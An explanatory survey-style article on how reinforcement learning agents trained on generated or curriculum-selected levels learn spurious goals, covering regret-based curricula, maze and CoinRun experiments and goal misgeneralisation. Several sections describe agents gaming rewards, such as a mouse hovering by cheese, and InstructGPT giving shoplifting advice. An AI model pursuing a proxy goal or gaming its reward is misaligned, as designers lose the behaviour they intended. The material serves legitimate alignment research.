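# Detecting spurious generalisation in agents trained on automatically generated curricula

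## What is spurious generalisation?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a game or a physics simulation, receives numerical rewards for what it does, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Often a second program builds thousands or millions of variants of the environment, and an algorithm may choose which of them the agent practises on next. An agent trained this way can collect nearly all the available reward and still have learned the wrong behaviour. Spurious generalisation is an umbrella term for behaviour that succeeds in training by relying on a regularity that need not hold elsewhere. The term is not standard, and researchers usually write of overfitting, shortcut learning, spurious correlation or goal misgeneralisation, each of which covers only some of these cases.

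### Agents, rewards and levels

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic loop. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment changes in response. The reward is a number that scores the step. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action; in most current work a neural network computes it, and training consists of adjusting the network's parameters. One run from a starting point to an end is an episode, and the return is the total reward over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

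G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so reaching it sooner gives a slightly higher return. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

A level is one instance of an environment, such as a single maze with its walls, starting square and prize. A level generator is a program that produces levels from a random seed or a list of parameters. Procgen, OpenAI's research suite of 16 arcade-style games, uses seeds. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) describes generators that set the layout, the artwork, and where and when each object appears. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a common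 protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels and then test on the generator's full range of levels.

The training distribution is how often each sort of level appears in training, and the deployment distribution is how often each appears in use. Some designers keep the training distribution fixed, which is called domain randomisation. Others let an algorithm change it as the agent improves, which produces an automatic curriculum. Either way, the deployment distribution may be quite different, as when a robot trains in simulation and then has to work in a real room.

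Game developers used generated levels long before machine learning researchers did. Risi and Togelius (2019), in *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation*, recount that the makers of *Rogue* (1980) wanted their own game to surprise them, so they wrote an algorithm that built new dungeons for every session. *Elite* (1984) fitted thousands of planets into a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory by rebuilding each star system from a seed. Machine learning researchers use generators for a different reason. The Atari games, long the standard benchmark, have fixed levels and very little randomness, so an agent can fit itself to one particular sequence of events. A generator lets researchers train agents on endlessly varied levels and keep some back for testing. Risi and Togelius hope that this variety will push learning systems towards the general properties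 of a task and away from "spurious elements found in the training examples". As one success, they cite a quadrotor navigation policy that was trained entirely in simulation, with heavily randomised rendering, and then flew a real quadrotor without further training.

*DiscoGen* (2026), a work on generating machine-learning research tasks, notes that generators also make automatic curricula possible, because an algorithm can only choose among levels if it has a large supply of them. The case for generators has since been extended to agents built on language models. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that these agents usually train in a narrow set of fixed environments, and that their performance often collapses when the interface or the rules change. They propose generating environments with different rules. They say that learned simulators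 offer broader coverage, but that environments written as code are easier to control and check.

Training on automatically generated levels relies on variety to remove false regularities, but variety only removes a regularity if the features involved vary. Whatever the generator's designer held constant, or nearly constant, stays that way across a million levels, and an agent can come to depend on it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on modified Procgen games with widely varied layouts. The agents still learned to go to the wrong place because one feature that mattered had not varied.

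### A hundred mazes

For example, a mouse in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 1 for simplicity. The designer generates 100 training mazes, all with different walls. The cheese is in the top left corner in 98 of them and well off the route to that corner in the other 2.

Now compare two policies. One goes to the cheese wherever it is, succeeds in all 100 mazes and has an average return of 1.00. The other ignores the cheese and goes to the top left corner, which succeeds in 98 mazes and gives an average return of 0.98. The designer then deploys both in mazes where the cheese can be anywhere. The cheese-seeker still scores 1.00. The corner-seeker navigates the unfamiliar mazes as skilfully as before, but it goes to the empty corner and stays there. It succeeds only in the occasional maze where the cheese happens to be on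 its route, so the gap between the two policies grows from 0.02 in training to nearly 1.

That 0.02 difference would have been a poor warning, because a designer cannot tell from the average alone whether a mouse has the wrong goal or is just inefficient at reaching the cheese. A cheese-seeking mouse that gets lost in 3 mazes out of 100 scores 0.97, which ranks it below the corner-seeker. With the discount factor back at 0.99, a cheese-seeking mouse that takes two extra steps in every maze loses 1.99 per cent of its return, almost exactly what the corner-seeker loses by missing the cheese in 2 mazes out of 100.

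Testing on new mazes from the same generator does not help much. The corner-seeker scores about 0.98 on those too, so the designer sees no drop between training and test that would suggest a problem. If the designer tests on only 50 new mazes, the chance that all of them have the cheese in the corner is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36 per cent, and in that case both policies score 1.00.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data yet differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that its design and training method favour, and on chance factors such as its random starting values. A training score measures behaviour only on the training levels, so if two policies behave almost identically there, the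 score cannot show which one the agent has learned.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) built this maze and trained agents on fixed mixtures of levels. The agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in roughly 10 per cent of the training mazes, so the 2 per cent in the example is well below the threshold. The threshold depends on the task. In another of the paper's mazes, the misleading landmark was a dish that usually sat with the cheese, and separating the two in about 1 per cent of training mazes was enough for the agent to learn to seek the cheese.

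The true goal is what the designer rewards, which for the mouse is reaching the cheese. A proxy goal is another objective that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training, such as reaching the corner. A distinguishing level is one where an agent pursuing the proxy goal scores badly on the true goal. Two of the 100 training levels are distinguishing levels. The corner-seeker's regret, roughly the return it fails to collect, is as large as possible on those two and zero on the other 98. Moving the cheese does not always produce a distinguishing level, because the mouse may run into the cheese on its way to the corner.

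Saying that a mouse "seeks" the corner is shorthand for a pattern of behaviour. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, and their definition does not require the system to represent the goal internally or desire it.

This training set does contain evidence against the corner-seeker, which scores 0 out of 2 on the distinguishing levels, but someone has to think to look at those levels separately. If the cheese had been in the corner in all 100 levels, there would have been no such evidence, and the designer would have had to make new mazes with the cheese moved. Not every generator allows that. If a single seed determines the whole level, the designer can't keep the same walls and move only the cheese. This is one reason why Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks that rely on random generation alone. They recommend generators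 that also have factors an experimenter can set by hand.

### Four ways to go wrong

Memorisation is another fault, like corner-seeking, that a good training score can conceal. A mouse that trains on a handful of mazes may just learn a string of turns for each maze it recognises. Cobbe and colleagues produced this failure on purpose by training agents on Procgen games in which the levels always came in the same order. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, giving what the researchers call "an illusion of meaningful progress". When the levels came in a random order, the agents showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. Memorisation is the easiest of these faults to expose, because testing the agent on any new maze from the same generator will reveal it.

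Reliance on an irrelevant cue is harder to catch. Suppose the generator mistakenly always darkens the wall on the side of the correct first turn. A policy that turns towards the dark wall will do well in every maze the generator can produce, old or new, but will fail when the wall colours change. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) attribute this weakness to ordinary reinforcement learning having no built-in way to model cause and effect. The agent learns that dark walls and success go together, but the method doesn't test whether one causes the other. They expect the problem to be worst when an agent learns from recorded data or sees only part of its surroundings. Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Risi and Togelius describe a network that relied more on texture than on shape to recognise objects, until it was trained on pictures such as a cat with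 the skin of an elephant.

The remaining two faults differ in what the agent does once the situation has changed. In a capability failure, it stops doing anything sensible, whereas in goal misgeneralisation it competently pursues the wrong goal, even though the training reward was correct. Shah and colleagues show both in a single agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, a partner always took the correct route, so the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left its view alone and replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the new partner and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them.

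An agent that does nothing or moves at random in that environment usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas the follower's total was heavily negative. Abdel Sadek and colleagues connect this contrast with a distinction that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2018 between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the system does not cope with a novel situation and performs poorly. In a malign failure, it still acts capably, but towards an objective nobody intended. Benign failures can still hurt people if a machine breaks down at the wrong moment. According to Langosco and colleagues, incompetence leads to accidents, while an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

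More than one of these four terms can apply to the same agent. Memorising and cue reliance describe what a policy depends on, whereas capability failure and goal misgeneralisation describe how it fails when that is missing. A mouse that has memorised its mazes will usually fail to navigate a new one, which is a capability failure. The corner-seeker also depends on a cue, its position in the maze, but reaching that position has become its goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation, which concerns shortcuts in what to aim for, from most work on shortcut learning, which concerns shortcuts in how to act. This distinction can be hard to apply in practice. If a mouse follows dark walls all the way through a maze, it may be using a bad method of finding cheese, or it may have dark walls as its goal. Some capability failures involve no false regularity, as when a maze is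 simply too big for the network to handle.

### When the reward itself is wrong

In all of these cases the reward was correct, but the agent generalised wrongly from it. In reward hacking, by contrast, the reward is misspecified, and the agent maximises it with results the designer did not want. Murphy illustrates this with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a system that earns reward for making paper clips and converts the whole world into a paper clip factory, because its user forgot to state any limits. Shah and colleagues call this kind of flaw specification gaming.

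Suppose the maze's designer, hoping to encourage the mouse, gives it a small reward for every step it spends next to the cheese, and the episode ends when the mouse eats. A mouse that hovers beside the cheese without eating it may well earn more than one that eats. We can distinguish this fault from the corner-seeker's by scoring the bad behaviour with the designer's own reward. When the cheese is moved, the corner-seeker earns 0, which correctly marks its behaviour as a failure. The hovering mouse scores highly in both training and deployment, so its fault can't be detected by measuring return. Training on more mazes with the cheese in odd places gives the corner-seeker a reason to change, but the hovering mouse would still be rewarded for hovering.

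A reward can also be sound on ordinary levels and faulty on rare ones, in which case the two problems overlap. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward remains reliable on distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be misspecified in these corner cases. If the reward is wrong on those levels, adding more of them to the training set would reinforce the error.

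## How does an automatic curriculum choose training levels?

Automatic curricula change the mix of levels as the agent learns. Many belong to unsupervised environment design (UED), a framework that Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls and the goal. A teacher algorithm sets those parameters to produce levels, and a student agent trains on them. UED methods differ in how the teacher scores levels and how it finds high-scoring ones.

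### What should the teacher look for?

Domain randomisation is the simplest case, because every level has the same score. Random sampling can miss ordinary situations. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) describes an agent that trained on grids with randomly scattered obstacles and then could not find the goal in a plain layout of four rooms. Random scattering could have produced that layout, but it hardly ever lines obstacles up into walls, so the agent had not learned to walk around walls.

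A teacher could instead look for the levels where the student scores worst. The trouble is that students score worst on levels nobody can solve, and Dennis and colleagues show such a teacher building mazes with unreachable goals. Their remedy was to score levels by regret, a quantity from decision theory. For a policy π on a level θ,

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

where U is the average return and π* is the best policy for that particular level.

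Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0 and there is no discounting, so the agent's average return is its success rate, p. The table compares three levels. Its last column gives another score, learnability, which is p(1 − p).

| Level | Best return | Agent's return | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Middling | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

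Suppose a teacher can choose between a level the agent always solves, a middling level it solves half the time but could learn to solve every time, and an impossible level. A teacher that minimises the agent's return picks the impossible level, where there is nothing to learn. A teacher that maximises regret, the gap between the best policy's return and the agent's, picks the middling level. Regret is zero on the impossible level because even the best policy fails there. A teacher that maximises learnability also picks the middling level, since learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

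A solvable level that the agent never solves has a regret of 1, the maximum, but a learnability of 0. For a mouse that always goes to the corner, most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are levels of this kind. This affects whether either score can help correct a wrong goal.

If the teacher keeps pushing regret up and the student keeps pushing it down, they may settle at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. The student then has a minimax regret policy, one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that when success and failure earn clearly different rewards, such a policy succeeds on every solvable level, provided that some policy can. The proof does not show that training will reach the equilibrium, and training with neural networks may not.

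### A teacher and two students

The best possible return on a level is usually unknown. Finding it requires an optimal policy for that level, which could mean a full training run for every level the teacher considers. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), uses a second student, the antagonist, as a stand-in for the optimal policy. The protagonist is the student the designer wants to train.

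In each round, the teacher builds a maze by placing the start, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time. Both students attempt the maze several times. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. Reinforcement learning then trains the protagonist to reduce this difference, and the antagonist and the teacher to increase it. The teacher gets no reward for a maze with an unreachable goal, because both students score zero.

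The mazes should get harder without anyone setting a schedule. With a discount factor of 0.99, an antagonist that reaches the goal in 10 steps earns about 0.90, and one that needs 50 steps earns about 0.61. If the protagonist fails in both mazes, the 10-step maze has the higher regret. The teacher therefore maximises regret by choosing the easiest maze that the protagonist still can't solve, and once the protagonist learns that maze, the teacher has to find a harder one.

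Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed. PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and one called Maze in 18 per cent. Agents whose teacher minimised their return solved Labyrinth in 10 per cent of trials and never solved Maze. Agents trained with domain randomisation never solved either. These percentages are rough because they come from ten trials for each of five training runs.

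PAIRED's estimate compares the students with each other, so it can be wrong about what is achievable. For example, a solvable maze that defeats both students scores zero. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found a different problem in a car-racing simulation. The teacher gradually came to generate simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The protagonist ended up driving badly even on easy tracks, and did worse than an agent trained with domain randomisation.

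### Replaying and editing levels

In prioritised level replay, a generator produces random levels, and the algorithm only selects which ones the agent should play again. It does not use a trained teacher. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, designed the method for generators that can be controlled only through a seed.

The method relies on the agent's value function, which predicts future return from the current situation. After each episode, the algorithm compares these predictions with what happened and uses the average size of the error as the level's score. The reasoning is that errors should be large on levels at the edge of the agent's ability, because the outcome there keeps changing. On a level far beyond its ability, the agent fails every time, so the value function soon predicts failure accurately.

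The algorithm ranks the levels by score and samples them in proportion to 1/rank, with a temperature setting that strengthens or weakens the preference for high-ranked levels. At a temperature of 1, three stored levels would get shares of about 55, 27 and 18 per cent. Scores go out of date as the agent changes, so the algorithm reserves some of its sampling for levels the agent has not played for a long time. On Procgen, with the usual 200 training levels per game, the method improved test returns significantly in 10 of the 16 games. Combined with a method that alters the agent's input images, it achieved an average test return over 76 per cent above a standard baseline.

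The original version also trains the agent on each new random level. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues showed that this weakens the minimax regret guarantee, because it biases the agent towards policies that suit unstructured levels at the expense of the worst case. Their robust version uses a new level only to compute its score and updates the agent only on replayed levels, so the agent trains on less data. In car racing, the robust version made half as many updates as the original but scored higher on copies of 20 Formula One tracks. In the mazes, it needed well under 250 million steps to beat PAIRED agents that had trained for 3 billion.

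The robust version also needs a score closer to regret, because a prediction error can be large whether the agent does better or worse than predicted. One substitute, positive value loss, counts only errors in which the agent did better. Another, maximum Monte Carlo, takes the highest return the agent has achieved on the level, subtracts the value function's current prediction, and averages the result over the episode. If an agent once earned 1 on the middling level and now predicts 0.4, the estimate is 0.6, which is the true regret.

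Random generation becomes inefficient when useful levels are rare. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which makes small random changes to levels that have already proved useful. In a maze, it might add or remove a block, or move the goal. The agent then plays the edited maze without learning from it, and ACCEL stores the maze only if its estimated regret is high. This method assumes that similar levels have similar regret.

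ACCEL started from empty rooms and produced mazes with more blocks and longer solutions than the other methods did. Its solve rate on held-out mazes, averaged over the middle half of results, was close to 100 per cent, compared with less than 80 per cent for robust replay.

### What the estimates actually track

Both estimates depend on the agent's own predictions. Suppose an agent can see only part of a maze and always solves it, but predicts a return of 0.6. Maximum Monte Carlo then gives the maze a score of 0.4, although the agent's regret is 0. If the agent has never solved a solvable maze, its best return so far is 0 and the estimate is at most 0, although its regret is 1. Such errors favour levels the agent can already solve.

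Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found this bias in practice. They took the best agent trained with prioritised level replay in a simulated robot-navigation task and collected 2,500 levels, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that mastered levels also received high priority. As a result, the agent spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the agent, which sees little of its surroundings, predicts returns too poorly for either estimate to work.

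Their alternative, sampling for learnability, measures success directly. In the default settings, the agent first plays 5,000 random levels without learning from them. The algorithm calculates p(1 − p) for each level, where p is the agent's chance of success, and stores the 1,000 levels with the highest scores. For the next 50 updates, half of the training levels come from this store and half are new random ones. The algorithm then builds a new store. The formula can be read as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, p, multiplied by the room left for improvement, 1 − p.

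In the single-robot task, average success on random levels was similar for all methods, but agents trained by sampling for learnability did better when each method was tested on its own worst levels. The researchers also tried a nearly exact version of regret, which scored levels by their failure rate, 1 − p, and chose only from solvable ones. It matched sampling for learnability, which suggests that the problem was in the estimates of regret, not in regret itself. The same score performed poorly when unsolvable levels were included, because a failure rate can't distinguish impossible levels from difficult ones. Learnability avoids this problem, but in this form it applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, and the extra play takes computing time.

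### When regret cannot fall

Choosing levels by regret can hold up learning even when regret is calculated exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other. Reaching it earns 1 and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. The best policy for either maze earns 1, but the agent can only guess, which earns 0 on average. Its regret is therefore 1, and more training cannot reduce it.

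The environment also contains ordinary mazes that the agent could learn, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. Regret on these mazes is at most 0.9, so the teacher keeps choosing the two T-mazes, each half the time, and the agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze. It would still have a minimax regret policy, because its largest regret is 1.0 however it performs on the ordinary mazes. The researchers call this regret stagnation.

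The algorithm ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) repeats the game between teacher and student in rounds. Once the first round has settled, it fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the teacher chose. It then removes those levels and starts a new round on the rest, where the agent can change its behaviour only in other situations. Each round keeps the earlier regret guarantee, and the worst regret on the remaining levels cannot rise. In tests with a lot of irreducible regret, ReMiDi kept learning after ordinary regret-based training had stalled. It is a proof of concept, since continuing until the teacher has chosen every level would be impractical in a large environment.

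Learnability has the same problem. An agent that guesses at random in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, which gives the mazes the highest possible learnability score, 0.25. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) point out the same weakness for levels whose outcome depends on luck in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*. They suggest also measuring learning progress, the change in success rate over time, which would be zero on such levels.

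### Is it the curriculum or the easy levels?

Most of these comparisons used mazes and other small simulations, and the adaptive methods often differed from domain randomisation in more than their choice of levels. ACCEL, for instance, began with empty rooms. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) examined this in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* They trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 curricula, using five random seeds for each combination (350 runs). Eight numbers described each terrain, including its slope, stairs, gaps and blocks, and a difficulty setting shrank all eight towards flat ground.

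Two of the curricula were controls that did not adapt to the robot. One sampled terrains at a tenth of full difficulty throughout training, and the other gave each terrain a random difficulty. The benchmark also included a standard terrain curriculum for legged robots, which raises the difficulty when at least half of the robots on a terrain succeed. The table gives percentage success rates for two robots, Go1 and Barkour. The random terrains were at a quarter of full difficulty, and the held-out terrains were structured courses, such as stairs and trenches, that no method had trained on.

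| Curriculum | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, full range | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Domain randomisation, easy | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Domain randomisation, mixed | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| Standard terrain curriculum | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| Robust level replay | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
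| Replay scored by learnability | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

On random terrains, easy levels account for most of the gain. Sampling easy terrains without any adaptation beat ACCEL on both robots. The test was fairly easy, which favours training on easy terrains. But domain randomisation over the full range was not among the best methods even on full-difficulty terrains, which it had trained on.

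The held-out results are more favourable to adaptation. ACCEL starts from the same easy terrains as the easy control, then edits and selects them. It beat that control on held-out terrain by 2 to 10 percentage points on all five robots. Some of that advantage may come simply from training on a wider range of difficulty, since the mixed control also beat the easy one on all five. ACCEL still scored higher than the mixed control on four robots.

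Gilewicz and colleagues counted how often each method was the best or not significantly worse than the best across 20 combinations of robot and test. The standard terrain curriculum met this criterion 13 times and ACCEL 11 times, while robust replay and full-range domain randomisation never met it. Replay scored by learnability did poorly on Barkour's random terrains but was the best method on its held-out terrain. For three of the five robots, the best method on random terrains was not the best on held-out ones, so a designer who tested only on random terrains would have picked a different curriculum. The study used five seeds and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so small differences in the table mean little. Performance on Go1 and Barkour was also still improving when training stopped.

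A curriculum may also look weak because the student has stopped learning well. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on varied physics puzzles for 2 billion steps. In the most complex puzzles, prioritised level replay kept giving high priority to levels with low learnability, while the agent's value function grew worse at ranking outcomes. That method scores levels using the value function, so a deteriorating student can distort its own curriculum. Without changing the selection rules, the researchers limited the size of the network's parameters and changed how it learned to predict returns. This improved results under prioritised replay, ACCEL and sampling for learnability, and also under domain randomisation. Domain randomisation has no adaptive curriculum to distort, so at least part of the problem was in the learner.

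### Generating tasks and rules as well

All of these methods vary the level but keep the task fixed. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) introduced ATLAS, which builds a curriculum of pairs, each with a level and an instruction such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Random pairs are often impossible, because the instruction may require a ball when the level has none. ATLAS applies robust replay or ACCEL to the pairs and can edit either the level or the instruction. It can also turn a partly completed attempt into a new problem by making the point the agent reached the new start or the new finish. When the researchers drew tasks and levels independently, agents trained with domain randomisation solved almost nothing, while those trained with robust replay or ACCEL did far better. The advantage of a curriculum was much clearer here than with the robots,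 probably because agents could learn from so few of the random problems.

Language models can now write levels as program code, which allows a curriculum to change the rules as well as the layout. *SPADE* (2026) generates executable environments this way and selects among them using a hint-based estimate of regret. DiCode, built by Mitsides and colleagues, works in Craftax, a survival game in which agents must gather materials and make tools before they can explore deeper floors. A language model receives an existing level and a summary of the agent's performance, then writes a new level. It might give the agent equipment at first and remove it in a later level.

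After 2 billion steps, DiCode agents had an average return of 48.55 in unseen worlds, compared with 41.59 for the strongest alternative. They defeated the gnome warrior, an enemy, in 15 per cent of episodes, while agents trained with other methods never did. When the researchers withheld the agent's results and the existing level from the language model, the average return fell to 41.12, no better than training without a curriculum.

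DiCode also needed a correction to its rewards. Craftax rewards agents for simple things such as eating and collecting materials, and without a further incentive they pursued those rewards and ignored the goal the language model had set. A low success rate could then mean either that a level was too hard or that the agent was not attempting it, which made the learnability scores misleading. Mitsides and colleagues added a bonus for completing the goal and raised it as the agent improved, so that it remained the largest reward available.

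## Why can an agent learn the wrong goal from a correct reward?

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) believe that their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. They altered Procgen games so that a proxy goal earned as much, or nearly as much, as the true goal in training, and then tested the agents on levels where the proxy earned less. They trained most of the agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The paper was an early version of the 2022 work by Langosco and colleagues.

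### Coins, cheese and keys

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on that version and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin only when it happened to run into it.

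The next experiment used mazes like those in the example of the corner-seeking mouse. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved it, the agent still went to that corner.

A second maze experiment removed position as a cue. The agent trained to reach a yellow gem placed at random, and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) later re-ran the 2022 version of this experiment, which used a yellow line in training and then offered a yellow gem and a red line. The agent in the 2022 version also followed the colour. Neither choice is wrong in itself, but a designer who wanted an agent that collects gems would have got one that collects yellow things.

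In the last game, keys and chests, the agent earns reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. Test levels reversed this ratio, so the agent needed only half the keys. It still collected all of them before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

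Koch and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of training levels, and tested them all with random coins. Agents ran past the coin to the end of the level less often as this share rose. adamShimi, commenting on a blog post of the same results, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), read the graph as showing that 2 per cent of random coins cut this failure to about a third. He also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as random coins became more common. He guessed that a few random coins discourage an agent from just running right, but give it too little practice at anything harder.

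When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins throughout the level, so the training positions need not cover every possibility.

### Shields, trees and needless questions

Shah and colleagues set three conditions for calling a failure goal misgeneralisation. The system must do well in training and badly in the new situation. It must visibly keep its abilities in the new situation, including those it would need to achieve the true goal. There must also be some non-trivial task that it performs almost as well as possible. Langosco and colleagues' definition does not require that the system could have achieved the true goal. This requirement excludes, for instance, a mouse that goes to the corner because it cannot navigate anywhere else. Deciding what a network could have done is difficult, and Shah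 and colleagues provisionally count a system as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it good at that task.

In their monster gridworld, an agent shares a 14 by 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. The agent receives a reward of 1 for collecting an apple and -1 for colliding with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone. The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on episodes of 200 steps.

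Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so training only on short episodes does little to teach an agent the difference between "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters". In the longer test episodes, agents often destroyed every monster. Agents trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields, which were now useless, and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

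Training and testing used the same rules and starting layouts. The agents reached the unfamiliar situation through their own success, by playing for longer. The training data also contained evidence against the wrong goal, because apples earned reward and shields never did. The agents learned the wrong goal only partly, and their behaviour fell somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when they were useful.

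In a second gridworld, the agent learns continuously, with no resets and no separate test. It earns 1 for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. At first the agent chops so clumsily that any improvement raises its reward. It then becomes good enough to fell nearly every tree. Although the reward is correct, the agent learns to leave some trees standing only after a long period of earning almost nothing. When the researchers let the regrowth rate fall to zero, the forest never recovered.

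Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. Given a problem with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. InstructGPT, a model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, is a less clear example. It gave detailed advice on shoplifting, and may have generalised wrongly from harmless questions. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, so the feedback itself may have favoured such advice, in which case the reward was wrong.

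These cases show that the failure can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it does, because researchers designed many of them to produce it. The agent that followed its partner through the coloured spheres is an exception, since researchers found its behaviour in a system built for another purpose.

### When two goals fit the same evidence

An agent can learn the wrong goal even without a neural network. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights by finding weights that reproduce a customer's past choices. It scores each flight as a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 or 0). The customer, Alice, has true weights of −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant happens to find the weights 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive night flights.

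| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score, Alice's weights | Score, assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First booking, chosen | 7 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| First booking, rejected | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
| First booking, rejected | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |
| Second booking, chosen | 8 | 0 | 1 | −11 | 10 |
| Second booking, rejected | 5 | 1 | 1 | −13 | 2 |
| Second booking, rejected | 7 | 1 | 0 | −12 | 2 |

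Both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight Alice picked each time, because in these examples the only non-stop flight always left at night. Suppose she then chooses between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 9. Her own weights give −4 and −12, so she would take the day flight. The assistant's weights give 4 and 11, so it books the night flight. More bookings like the first two would not help distinguish the two sets of weights.

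Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the general point as a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Let U be the true goal and V another goal. Training is ambiguous between U and V if both goals have the same optimal policies under every condition available in training. V diverges substantially from U if, under some other condition, every policy that is optimal for V does very badly on U. The lemma is that if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, and the training method might produce any of the agents that are optimal in training, then it may produce one that pursues V in new conditions.

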